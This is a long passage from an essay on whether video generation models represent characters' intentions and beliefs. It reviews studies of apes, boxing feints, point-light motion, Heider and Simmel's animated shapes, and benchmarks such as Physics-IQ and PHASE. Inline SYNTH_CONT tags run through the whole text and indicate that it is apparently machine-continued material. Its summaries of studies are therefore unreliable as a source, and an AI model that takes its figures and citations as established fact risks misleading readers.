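The prompt often states the intention, so the model does not have to infer it. If the prompt says that one man feints, p(I | zₜ, c) is 1 for the feint from the start. The model must still produce movements that fit the intention and, unless the prompt also describes the flinch, a suitable reaction from the defender. A model that continues a video from its opening frames, with no informative prompt, comes closer to the forecasting in the original argument.

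### A button that makes characters wave

The behaviour of a generated character can come from the prompt. *HelloWorld* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a video world model (a video generator that a user can steer) in which characters respond to the viewer. The user supplies an image, a camera path and a text that names a gesture, such as waving or nodding, then presses a button to choose when the character makes it.

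The researchers started from LTX-2.3, a video generator that could already render a wide range of social interactions. They fine-tuned it on 156 clips it had generated, mainly to teach it to follow a camera path without losing those interactions. To control when a gesture happened, they blocked the part of the network that reads the prompt from using the words for that gesture outside the chosen seconds.

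The researchers tested HelloWorld on 400 combinations of image, gesture, camera path and timing. A separate model classified the gesture in each clip from eight options and identified when it happened. HelloWorld performed the right gesture in 41.4% of clips, slightly less often than the original LTX-2.3 at 42.5%. Its timing was right in 81.7% of the clips with an interaction, compared with 52.6% for LTX-2.3 and 36.7% for HelloWorld without the block on the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned on real videos that contained no social interaction, gesture accuracy fell to 36.4%.

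The ability to render gestures therefore came from ordinary video training, and the researchers added control over when the gestures occur. This partly supports the idea that social behaviour can emerge without special training. But the user decides what the character does and when. The system has no separate step in which the character notices the viewer and decides to respond, so a wave at the right moment is not evidence that the model represents a wish to greet anyone.

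### Adding mental variables on purpose

Researchers disagree about whether such representations will appear on their own. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, suggests that a "mental world model", which represents an agent's internal states, intentions and preferences, may emerge in later generations of models of the physical world. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, treat it as something engineers have to design, and criticize existing world models for leaving out mental states. Neither survey includes an experiment on video generators that resolves the question.

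In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tested how much explicit mental variables help a system predict what people will do. They illustrated the idea with a variant of the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away.

Their system, MENTIS, makes a language model work through such a scene in stages. The model first writes down the physical state and each person's beliefs, goals and feelings. It then works out what the target person can see and infer, and simulates the outcome of each of six possible actions. It scores how well each outcome fits the person's mental state, the physical situation and social norms, and a fixed rule selects the action with the highest total.

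The test set has 448 scenes, of which 320 are text, 100 are images and 28 are videos with sound. In each, the system must choose the target person's most likely next action. Fei and Zhao ran it with eight language models, five from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The table gives average F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average over eight models |
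|---|---|
| Sees only the six options | 31.3 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons in writing first | 74.6 |
| Takes the majority answer from six such attempts | 77.9 |
| Fills in a structured physical and mental state | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical part | 71.4 |

People scored 98.5 on the same task. Removing the mental part lowered every model's score, by 12.1 points on average, and removing the physical part lowered scores even more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system beat direct answers by 26.4 points in scenes between people but by only 14.0 in scenes about objects and resources. This is what we would expect if the mental variables help where minds matter most. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because six attempts at written reasoning still scored 10 points lower than the full system.

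Explicit mental modelling helped models predict human decisions in Fei and Zhao's experiment, but their conclusion that it is necessary is too strong. A model that answered directly, without writing down anyone's beliefs, scored twice as high as one that saw only the options. It may have represented beliefs in its activations or relied on associations between situations and actions. The experiment can't distinguish these because Fei and Zhao changed what the models wrote down and didn't examine their activations.

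The results also can't be applied to video generators. The systems in the experiment were language models, trained on text full of words such as "thinks" and "wants", and they chose between written options even when the scene was a video. Fei and Zhao warned against reading the scores as evidence that a language model has a theory of mind. They also observed that video generators don't by default maintain explicit variables for what someone falsely believes or privately intends. But that describes how engineers build these systems, and a network could still have learned such variables implicitly.

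Finding such a variable would not be enough either. *AffectWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well eight models predict behaviour driven by emotion, points out that representing an emotion doesn't establish that it influences what happens next. Similarly, a video model could contain information about the attacker's plan, perhaps left over from the prompt, while the visible positions of his feet and fist alone determined the next movement it generated.

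## Behaviour rules as an alternative to representing minds

If the visible positions of feet and fists are enough to determine what a generated fighter does next, the model may not need to represent what he wants or believes, and could rely on behaviour rules instead. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, a study of whether dogs understand what people can see, gives a typical rule, that someone will approach an object if her eyes are open and her body faces it. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether rules like this explain what apes do. Their arguments make the best case against premise 3 and also weaken premise 2.

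### Chimpanzees competing for food

Low-ranking chimpanzees tend to avoid food that a dominant animal is likely to take. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello used this to test whether a chimpanzee understands what its rival knows. *Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) describes how the three researchers kept a dominant and a subordinate on opposite sides of a room, each behind a door. An experimenter put food in one of two cups between them while either the subordinate alone or both animals watched. The subordinate then got a head start. It often went for the food if it alone had watched, but less often if the dominant had watched too.

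In a simpler version, both animals could see one piece of food, and only the subordinate could see another. The subordinate strongly preferred the piece that its rival couldn't see. According to *Vicarious representation*, other researchers disputed this result, but it has since replicated, so the main disagreement is about how to explain it.

The natural explanation is that the subordinate realises the dominant saw the food and therefore knows where it is. Povinelli and Vonk replied that the subordinate could realise this only by noticing something visible, namely that the dominant was facing the cup when the food went in. That fact is already enough to predict that the dominant will go to the cup. Write C for the visible cue, M for the mental state and B for the predicted behaviour. A chimpanzee that reads minds works in two steps:

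M = g(C)  B = h(M)

Another chimpanzee could predict behaviour directly from the cue with the single rule B = h(g(C)), and its predictions would always match those of the first. Philosophers call this the logical problem. It arises for the same reason that intention dropped out of the formula for forecasting a feint.

Hare and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations with extra conditions. In one, a dominant animal watched the experimenter hide the food, and then a different dominant animal came through the door. The subordinate should be bolder with the newcomer, who doesn't know where the food is. But Povinelli and Vonk pointed out that a behaviour rule makes the same prediction, since the first animal was present and facing the food when it was hidden and the second was absent. They expected each new control to prompt another, without end.

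They thought that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and know what tends to follow, rather than merely linking single sights to single responses. In 2007 Povinelli and Derek Penn extended the criticism to the evidence for theory of mind in nonhuman animals generally.

The fight example has the same problem. If the generated defender watches his opponent rehearse the feint and later hits back instead of covering up, the model isn't using the simplest rule, that a man covers up when a fist comes at him fast. But it could be using the same rule with an exception for a man who was facing his opponent during a rehearsal.

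The attacker's side of the feint doesn't require representing beliefs either. Povinelli and Vonk observed that a deceptive chimpanzee wants another chimpanzee to behave in a certain way, for instance to move away from some food. It only has to know how its own behaviour affects the other's. Likewise, the attacker wants his opponent's guard to go up, and any model trained on enough filmed fights could learn that a punch towards the face has that effect.

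### Thirty links or eleven

Longer rules give the model more to learn from footage. Suppose six cues affect whether the defender expects a real blow: a fast arm, weight on the attacker's front foot, an angry face, a shout from the corner, no feints so far, and a clear view of the attacker. Suppose also a defender who expects a blow responds in five ways: he raises his guard, leans back, shuts his eyes, tenses his stomach and abandons his own attack. A model that links every cue directly to every response needs 6 × 5 = 30 links. If all the cues feed into one intervening variable, which drives all the responses, it needs only 6 + 5 = 11.

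| Cues | Responses | Direct links | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 40 |

With two cues and two responses the variable saves nothing, but the saving grows quickly as the number of situations increases. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed in the 1990s that this kind of structure could distinguish reading minds from reading behaviour. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner said his proposal came closest to being able to settle the dispute.

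Economy alone doesn't show which structure a system has, but the two structures can also lead to different behaviour. The philosopher Elliott Sober set out a way of testing them against each other in 1998. A simple numerical version shows how this is possible. Let wᵢⱼ be the strength with which cue i produces response j. Direct links allow any 30 values. With a single variable, each value has to be a product:

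wᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much cue i raises the expectation of a blow, and bⱼ is how strongly that expectation produces response j. If a shout makes the man raise his guard half as much as a fast arm does, it must also make him lean back half as much, and the same ratio must hold for every other response. Direct links from cues to responses needn't have this pattern.

The variable also affects how a model generalises from new training. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on clips in which fighters raise their guard when a green light comes on. If its characters then also lean back and abandon their attacks at the green light, the model has probably linked the light to a variable that already controlled all of these responses. But it might simply have learned that a raised guard and leaning back go together.

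Povinelli and Vonk accepted that chimpanzees have intervening variables, and that one could imagine data that mental states would explain more simply. But they thought behavioural categories could explain the actual data. The middle variable in the food experiment could be "was facing the cup", which reduces the number of links just as much as "knows where the food is". They added that anyone who attributes the mental variable to the chimpanzee must also attribute the behavioural one, which makes the mental explanation more complex.

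This answer is strong when all the cues have something visible in common, as different ways of facing a cup do, but weaker when they don't. A fast arm, a shouted warning and the memory of earlier rounds look nothing alike, but each gives the defender a reason to expect a blow. If one state inside a model responded to all of these, and its effect also depended on what the defender wanted, so that a boxer bribed to lose left his face open, the state would have most of the features of what we call a belief, and calling it a category of behaviour would be a stretch. The economy argument therefore gives premise 3 some support, but only for models that handle many varied situations correctly, and one convincing video of a fight isn't evidence that a model does.

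### Buckets, masks and barriers

Povinelli and Vonk thought that one kind of experiment, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, could escape the logical problem. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets people wearing the buckets. If she begs only from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be following a rule about how people in blue buckets behave, because she has never seen any before. She must be using her own experience to work out what the other person can see. Researchers call this the goggles experiment, after a version with mirrored goggles.

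Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks tried something similar with 18-month-olds. Some children wore an opaque blindfold, while others wore a trick one that looked the same but was see-through. An adult in a blindfold then turned towards an object. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) gives the results on a scale from −4 to 4, where higher scores mean the child more often looked where the adult seemed to be looking. The children who had worn the trick blindfold averaged 1.04 and the others 0.12.

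Karg and colleagues repeated this with 25 chimpanzees, using masks instead of blindfolds, and found no effect. The animals followed the experimenter's apparent gaze in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. The researchers then ran a competitive version in which 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a screen that the animals had been able to see through when it was open but that looked opaque to them once it was closed. The experimenter could still see through the screen from her side, and she pulled the food away if she saw a hand reaching in.

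The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time (13 or 14 choices out of 24), where chance would give 50%. The preference was statistically significant and disappeared in a control condition where the experimenter left the room. The chimpanzees showed no sign of learning over the trials, which counts against the idea that they had picked up a rule from losing food. But the effect was small, and the preference was no stronger when the second lid was plainly transparent.

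Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the design with a false-belief test. They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For about half the animals it was opaque, and the others found that they could see through it up close. All of them then watched the same video, in which a man sees someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. The man goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the person in the costume moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. When the man comes back, he reaches towards a point between the boxes.

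During this reach, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, where the man would falsely believe the object to be. The other group had no clear preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.033). However, the groups did not differ in which box the apes looked at first, and 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box. An earlier experiment with infants, which used blindfolds and a similar video, also found a difference, but it measured anticipatory looks with a method whose results have often failed to replicate.

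Heyes had objected that the infants who could see through the blindfold may have been less distracted by it in the video, and so noticed more of what happened to the toy. Kano and colleagues checked for this and found that one group of apes had paid as much attention as the other to the barrier and to the object's movements.

A more philosophical objection is that the apes may have learned only whether this barrier blocks a straight line from eyes to objects. They could then apply the ordinary rule that people search where they last had a clear line to the thing they want. Meltzoff and Brooks partly answered this objection, replying that even this requires learning how a barrier affects oneself and applying the lesson to someone else. Kano and colleagues endorsed that reply. According to its title, the study of dogs found that they did not use their experience of a barrier in this way. Kano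 and colleagues also acknowledged that a minimal theory of mind of the kind Butterfill and Apperly described would be enough to pass the test.

Povinelli has since lost much of his optimism. Twenty years after his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, he concluded that comparative psychologists' current approaches were "doomed to failure". That conclusion is more pessimistic than the results require. Although the barrier experiment didn't exclude every rule that someone might write afterwards, it excluded the simple rule that people search where they last saw something, because two groups of apes watched the same video and looked at it differently.

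A video model has never looked through a bucket, so it has no experience to project. The nearest equivalent would be a video that opens with a shot through a fighter's visor, which either shows the opponent or goes black. The video would then show the fight from outside, with the visor looking the same in both cases. If the fighter reacted to punches only after the clear shot, his behaviour would depend on what he could see, not on how the visor looked from outside. But Povinelli and Vonk also required that the subject had never watched others behave in connection with the cue. Films contain many point-of-view shots followed by reactions, and outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data to rule out similar examples.

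### Block's lookup table

Even perfect behaviour in generated video would not be enough to show that the model has a theory of mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and types the next line, so all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

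A similar machine could store a finished clip for every possible prompt. Its fighters would flinch only when they should, in every variation anyone requested, but nothing inside the machine would represent what the fighters believe. Behaviour alone therefore never entails a particular kind of processing, so premise 3 is false as a claim about what is strictly necessary.

Nobody could build this machine. If a user had only ten sensible choices for each word of a 20-word prompt, there would be 10²⁰ prompts to cover. A network with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The latent of the five-second clip described earlier has about 7 million numbers, so it takes up 14 megabytes at the same precision. The network would have room for only about 2,000 such clips. Real models may memorise some clips that occur often in their training data, but they can't handle most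 prompts by looking up a stored result.

So a defender of premise 3 can drop the word "only" and argue that representing intentions is the most likely way for a finite network to do so well. This weaker claim is still open to doubt, because a network too small to store every fight could still store general patterns of how fists and heads move, and combine them. The clearest experiments on whether video models do this are about rolling balls.

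### Imitation in small video models

For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In the simplest experiments, a ball rolled at a constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball moved sideways as it fell. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers measured how far the speeds in the generated video differed from the correct ones.

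For sizes and speeds within the range of the training data, the models were nearly perfect. The best one had an average error of 0.012 for the rolling ball, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring method. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times higher. More data didn't reliably help. As the training set for a medium-sized model grew from 30,000 videos to 3 million, its error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

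The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues chose eight types of object, which can make 70 groups of four, and kept ten of these groups out of training. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically implausible.

| Model size | Groups in training | Implausible, familiar groups | Implausible, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
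| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the number of training videos rose tenfold along with the number of groups.

To test the models on unfamiliar cases, Kang and colleagues trained one only on fast balls rolling right and then gave it slow ones, which it sped up. When they added mirror-image videos to the training data, slow balls sometimes reversed direction mid-clip. No law of motion would produce this, but copying the most similar training example could, if the closest match to a slow ball rolling right was a fast ball rolling left. They called this kind of copying "case-based" generalization.

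They also tested which features determine the closest match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given frames of a red square turned it into a ball as soon as those frames ended. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. Comparisons of the other pairs of features showed that colour had the most influence on the match, followed by size, velocity and shape.

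These results bear on premise 2. The rooftop fight combines familiar things in a new way, and Kang's models handled that kind of novelty best. They recombined objects successfully without having learned general laws, so we can doubt that a video model represents intentions even if it makes scenes it never saw. A harder test would be a situation that is rare in footage, such as a defender who knows that the punch is fake. If the model copies the nearest training example, he will probably shield himself anyway. If it matches fights the way Kang's models matched balls, his clothes could influence the generated action more than what he has seen does.

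The comparison has limits. Kang's models were tiny by commercial standards and were trained only on simple simulations. They also failed at a task that people find hard. As the researchers noted, scientists took centuries to work out the laws of motion. Other researchers have found physical quantities encoded in video models' activations, so a model that extrapolates badly may still represent speed. Still, Kang and colleagues showed that a model can produce smooth, accurate video without having learned the rule behind it.

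### Realism and physical understanding

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues looked for the same gap in large models trained on real footage. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 396 videos of 66 physical events, some chosen to be unusual, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A model receives the start of an event, as a single frame or up to three seconds of video, and generates the next five seconds. The score combines measures of where, when and how much things move with a measure of how closely the pixels match the real video. The researchers filmed every event twice, and a score of 100 means a generated video resembles the real one as closely as the two recordings resemble each other.

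The best of eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and the first Sora came last with 10.0. To measure realism, the researchers gave pairs of real and generated clips to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked it to pick the generated one. Gemini identified Sora's videos least often, 55.6% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figure for the next most realistic model was 74.8%.

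Part of Sora's low score comes from its frequent cuts to new shots, which the benchmark penalises even when the physics is good. But people who compared clips for physical plausibility also preferred VideoPoet to Sora, by 19 to 6. Across the eight models, realism and physical understanding had a correlation of −0.46, which was not significant (p = .249). Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. Without Sora, the published scores give a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. The more secure finding is that one model's videos can look the most real and score the worst on physics, so a realistic fight is poor evidence that the model understands even the physics of a punch.

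Motamed and colleagues still thought that a model might learn some physical principles just by watching, and they cited Kang's experiments as a sign that this could happen with enough data. Kang and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that scale alone would not be enough. The two groups differ mostly in emphasis, since more data helped with new combinations but did little for speeds outside the training range.

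Physics-IQ appeared at a conference in 2026, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes. Sora 2's rebounding basketball shots are one example. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs under realistic gravity and deforming as it hits the steps. These improvements make it harder to dismiss video models by pointing at their errors. But balls bounce in a great deal of footage, so such clips don't show whether the newer models can also handle the unusual cases that the older ones got wrong.

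*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. Requiring hard constraints on behaviour would be too strict a standard for theory of mind, because people who believe a punch is coming usually protect themselves, but not always. A model that represented their beliefs correctly would have to allow for the exceptions.

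## Intention that viewers see in movement

So far we have accepted premise 1, that the clip shows people acting on intentions, because the best clips look that way. That appearance could come from what the model put into the movement or from what viewers add as they watch. The more viewers add, the less we can learn about the model from a convincing feint.

### Triangles that fight

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, found that viewers see intention in the movement of simple shapes. They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The other 33 described living things, nearly always people, and 19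 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man is expecting a woman, who arrives with another man. The men fight, the couple escape, and the first man smashes up his house in a rage.

The researchers told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people, then asked about the shapes' characters and motives. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or domineering, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house to get away from the fight. The instruction must have encouraged such answers, but most of the first group, who were not given it, also thought the disc was hiding.

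The movements partly explain this agreement. People see a blow when the large triangle darts up to the small one and stops on contact, and the small one then moves off in the same direction. Motives are harder to identify. A disc that enters a house may be hiding, chasing someone or looking for something. Heider and Simmel wrote, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". Their viewers inferred the motive from what the other shapes were doing and from what happened before and after.

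A third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. One woman saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw parents quarrelling over a child. The film's makers had planned a fight and an escape but no story for the reversed version, so people can see intentions in movement that nobody designed to express them.

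The contrast between the two versions also suggests that viewers' agreement on a specific trick is a better measure than their general impression of purpose. If many viewers independently describe the same trick in a generated clip, its movements must be organised in a way that points to that trick, although the model may have taken that organisation from its training footage.

People can recognise a fight from the movement of a few points on each fighter's body. In *Differential orientation effect in the neural response to interacting biological motion*, researchers attached 13 markers to each of two people with experience of boxing or Muay Thai, and turned their fight into moving points of light. Viewers clearly recognised a fight in fragments lasting about a second. When the researchers swapped the fighters' positions, the two seemed to act independently, although each still made the same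 movements.

### What a reach reveals

Real movement carries some information about intention. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle either to drink or to pour. A classifier using 16 measurements of the hand and wrist identified the purpose of 92.3% of the reaches.

Viewers did much worse. The researchers scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eighteen people who watched 100 typical reaches, each ending as the fingers touched the bottle, averaged 0.608. Another group watched 256 reaches, including untypical ones, and averaged 0.531, which was not reliably better than guessing. The researchers then modelled which features viewers relied on, mainly the height of the wrist, and used the model to pick 100 reaches that should be easy to read. Viewers judged 67.7% of these correctly.

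Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, doubted that people can tell intentions from movement in everyday life. They filmed four actors from across a table reaching for a cup, either to drink from it or to move it. Hats hid the actors' eyes. In a preregistered experiment, 49 viewers identified the intention correctly 46.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A score this low suggests that many viewers shared a wrong idea of what reaching to drink looks like. But the researchers didn't measure how much the actors' movements differed, so the videos may have lacked the information needed to tell the intentions apart.

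The two sets of results are compatible. Movements contain traces of intention, but people can use them reliably only when the movement expresses the intention clearly. When viewers of a generated clip feel sure what a character is about to do, they probably rely mostly on the setting, the characters' faces and the events so far.

People's movements can reveal what they will do next even when they are competing. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026) had 38 pairs of people play 300 games each of rock-paper-scissors. A classifier correctly predicted a player's next move from the swing of the wrist 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Players seemed to gain little from this information. When the response based on the opponent's wrist movement differed from the one based on a model of learning from past wins and losses,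 players won 60.6% of the decisive games in which they followed the learning model, but only 42.7% when they followed the wrist. The 42.7% is puzzling, because a classifier that is right almost half the time should help anyone who responds to its predictions. Keck and colleagues inferred what players had read in each other's movements from the moves they chose, which they acknowledged is an indirect measure.

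A defender's reaction doesn't reliably show what he believes, either. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* describes an experiment in which boxers watched filmed attacks and feints and responded with a joystick. Experts responded to 47% of the feints, intermediates to 30% and beginners to 23%. *Stepovers and Signal Detection* discusses a similar result in savate, a French form of kick-boxing, and points out that ignoring a real attack is far worse than reacting to a fake one. The experts may therefore have reacted as a precaution. A viewer who sees a defender raise his guard and concludes that he was fooled could be wrong, even if the defender is a real boxer.

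### Copying the traces

An accurate copy of a movement preserves the information in it. A classifier can use a motion-capture file of people reaching for a bottle to distinguish reaching to drink from reaching to pour, but the file doesn't represent anyone's wish to drink. Video from a model that reproduced human movement closely enough would contain the same cues.

To do this in new clips, the model would have to learn how the start of a reach depends on what follows it. Researchers could check this by training a classifier on real reaches and running it on generated ones. But the model could succeed using only a behaviour rule that links the two parts of the movement.

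Even when people guess an intention correctly, that doesn't show that they represent it. Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023), in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, pointed out that someone who has to choose between "drink" and "pour" may just be sorting movements by wrist height. They therefore showed 20 people a reach followed by a photograph of a person drinking or pouring. The viewers only had to classify the photograph and could ignore the reach, but they responded faster when the reach matched the photograph. Scaliti and colleagues concluded that the reach had activated a representation of the intention. However, a learned association between certain reaches and the sight of someone drinking would also speed up the response, which is the same logical problem as in the chimpanzee experiments.

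### Twelve numbers for two people

Viewers' judgments about whether people are interacting may depend on even simpler information. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used silent three-second videos of two people in everyday situations. At least ten people had rated each video on five scales: the size of the scene, how far apart the two people were, how much they faced each other, whether they were communicating and whether they were physically acting together.

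Software estimated the positions of 45 joints on each person, which gives 270 coordinates for the pair. The researchers reduced these to 12 numbers for each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions. They averaged the numbers over the whole video, so the numbers did not describe movement. On average, the 12 numbers and the full set of joints differed by only 0.03 in their correlation with human ratings. The correlation was 0.29 lower when the researchers left out depth.

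The joint coordinates also predicted the ratings better than 74% to 99% of 351 neural networks trained on images or video, depending on the scale. Adding the 12 numbers to a network's own features usually improved its predictions. Predictions of who was facing whom improved for 99% of the networks, and predictions of physical interaction improved for 66%.

These results support only a limited conclusion about intention. Two of the scales, distance and facing, cover almost exactly what the 12 numbers measure. The scale for physical interaction covers both dancing and fighting, so a high rating doesn't show whether anyone wants to hurt anyone. Qin and Isik thought that judging motives and intentions probably requires more than these features. Still, a video generator that places and turns bodies correctly already supplies much of what people use to see an interaction, and it could learn to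 do that without representing anyone's goals.

A network trained on video doesn't necessarily organise social scenes as people do. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 judgments of which of three short videos was the odd one out. None of 14 vision networks matched these judgments as well as a language model given only captions. One of the networks, V-JEPA 2, was trained by prediction on roughly a million hours of video, but accounted for only 8.6% of the variation in how similar people found the videos. Fine-tuning it on human judgments doubled that to 17.2%, close to the 21.3% maximum set by how consistently people answered. Before fine-tuning, the network evidently lacked much of what people notice, or at least stored it in a form that the comparison missed. These networks analyse video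 rather than generate it, so a generator might differ.

### Working backwards from movement to goals

Simple cues become less reliable when viewers have to say what someone is trying to achieve. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) created PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two trapezoids move among walls, movable circles and four coloured landmarks. A program gives each trapezoid a goal, such as taking the blue circle to the red landmark or stopping the other trapezoid from doing so. This means that these animations, unlike the reversed film, have correct answers. People chose the right goal from 36 options 78% of the time, and correctly judged whether the pair were friendly, neutral or adversarial 89% of the time.

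The researchers compared people with SIMPLE, a program that infers goals by simulation. It starts with a hypothesis h about both characters' goals, their relationship and their strength. A planner works out what characters like that would do, and a physics engine calculates how they and the objects would move. SIMPLE then compares the simulated path ŝ with the path s in the animation:

P(h | s) ∝ P(s | h) P(h)  P(s | h) = exp(−β Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖)

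The first expression is Bayes' rule, as in the earlier account of running a theory of mind in reverse. In the second, the probability falls as the two paths move apart over the time steps t, and β sets how quickly it falls. SIMPLE repeatedly revises its hypotheses and favours those whose simulations fit the observed movement.

The planning program's answers correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The three alternatives all scored below 0.6: SocialGNN, a neural network trained on the animations; Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts video; and a version of the planning program without physics.

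The clearest difference came when both characters wanted the same circle but meant to take it to different places. Often both held on to it and pulled, as in a tug-of-war. SocialGNN frequently classified this as cooperation, probably because two characters moving along with one object look much like two characters carrying it together. It didn't identify the relationship correctly in any of these scenes, whereas SIMPLE did in 91%. SIMPLE was less accurate on the exact goals, with 59% correct compared with 76% for people.

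This is good evidence that some judgments about goals require more than the cues these alternatives used. But SIMPLE had an advantage because the researchers made the animations with the same kind of planner and physics engine that SIMPLE uses to explain them. Newer general-purpose models might also do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ying and colleagues acknowledged that people may often use quick heuristics instead of simulation, and that a neural network could learn to approximate SIMPLE's answers.

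PHASE also shows what a defender of premise 3 needs to find in a video model. In the program that made the animations, a goal is an explicit variable, and changing it changes what the character does. Viewers can't tell from the screen whether such a variable exists. In a separate test, people rated the programmed characters 3.98 out of 5 for behaving as humans would, and gave 4.06 to characters that humans steered with a keyboard.

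### Fights between people who are cooperating

Opponents in a tug-of-war can look like partners, while performers in a staged fight look like opponents even though they are working together. The character wants to hurt his enemy, but the performer wants to miss his colleague's jaw and make it look like a hit. *Emotional and Cognitive Responses to Theatrical Representations of Aggressive Behavior* defines aggressive behaviour as behaviour "meant to injure or irritate another person", so a stage punch only represents aggressive behaviour.

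Feints depend on the performer's purpose too. Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), in *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*, argued that a movement is deceptive only if the person making it means to deceive. A footballer who loses his balance while taking a penalty may send the goalkeeper the wrong way, but he hasn't feinted. By this standard, two performers in a choreographed feint aren't feinting at each other, because both have rehearsed it.

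None of these studies tested which intention, if any, a model trained on such fights would represent, so the following is inference. The performer's intention helps predict that the fist will pass beside the jaw and that the head will snap back anyway. The character's intention helps predict whom he attacks next and whether he stops when the other man surrenders. A model could reduce its error by representing either intention, or by learning the visible patterns without representing any intention.

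Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding the reality behind the data suggests that a video model would learn the intentions of the performers and choreographer, since those produced the movement. Captions are more likely to describe a man attacking his rival than two stuntmen working together, so training on them would favour the characters' intentions. The missed punches in the rooftop clip fit the performers' intentions better than the characters', but the model could have copied the punches without modelling anyone's intentions.

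The difference matters most for false belief. In a staged feint, the performer playing the defender knows that the punch will stop, and he flinches because the choreography requires it. Viewers think the character believes the punch will land, but nobody on the set believes this. A writer or choreographer worked out what the character would believe, and the performer moved accordingly. The footage therefore shows movements that people planned using their theory of mind, and a model can copy those movements without having a theory of mind.

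It is unclear how easily a model could tell staged fights from real ones. Raffan and colleagues describe an experiment by Runeson and Frykholm in which actors lifted a 4-kilogram box while pretending it weighed as much as 19 kilograms. Viewers who saw only points of light at the actors' joints were very good at spotting the pretence. But *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play* reports that adults often mistook children's real fights for play, and their play for real fights.

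One test would be to prompt a model for the same exchange of punches both as a televised boxing match and as a film scene. If the punches landed only in the boxing match, the model would have learned that the two kinds of fight differ, but perhaps only in style, like the differences in lighting and camera angles.

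## Tests of whether generated characters act on their beliefs and desires

Researchers can also use the prompt to change what a character wants or believes, then check whether the character's behaviour changes to match. This tests premise 3 more directly than a single convincing clip does, though a model could still produce the right action by following rules about how people behave.

### Video predictors and infants

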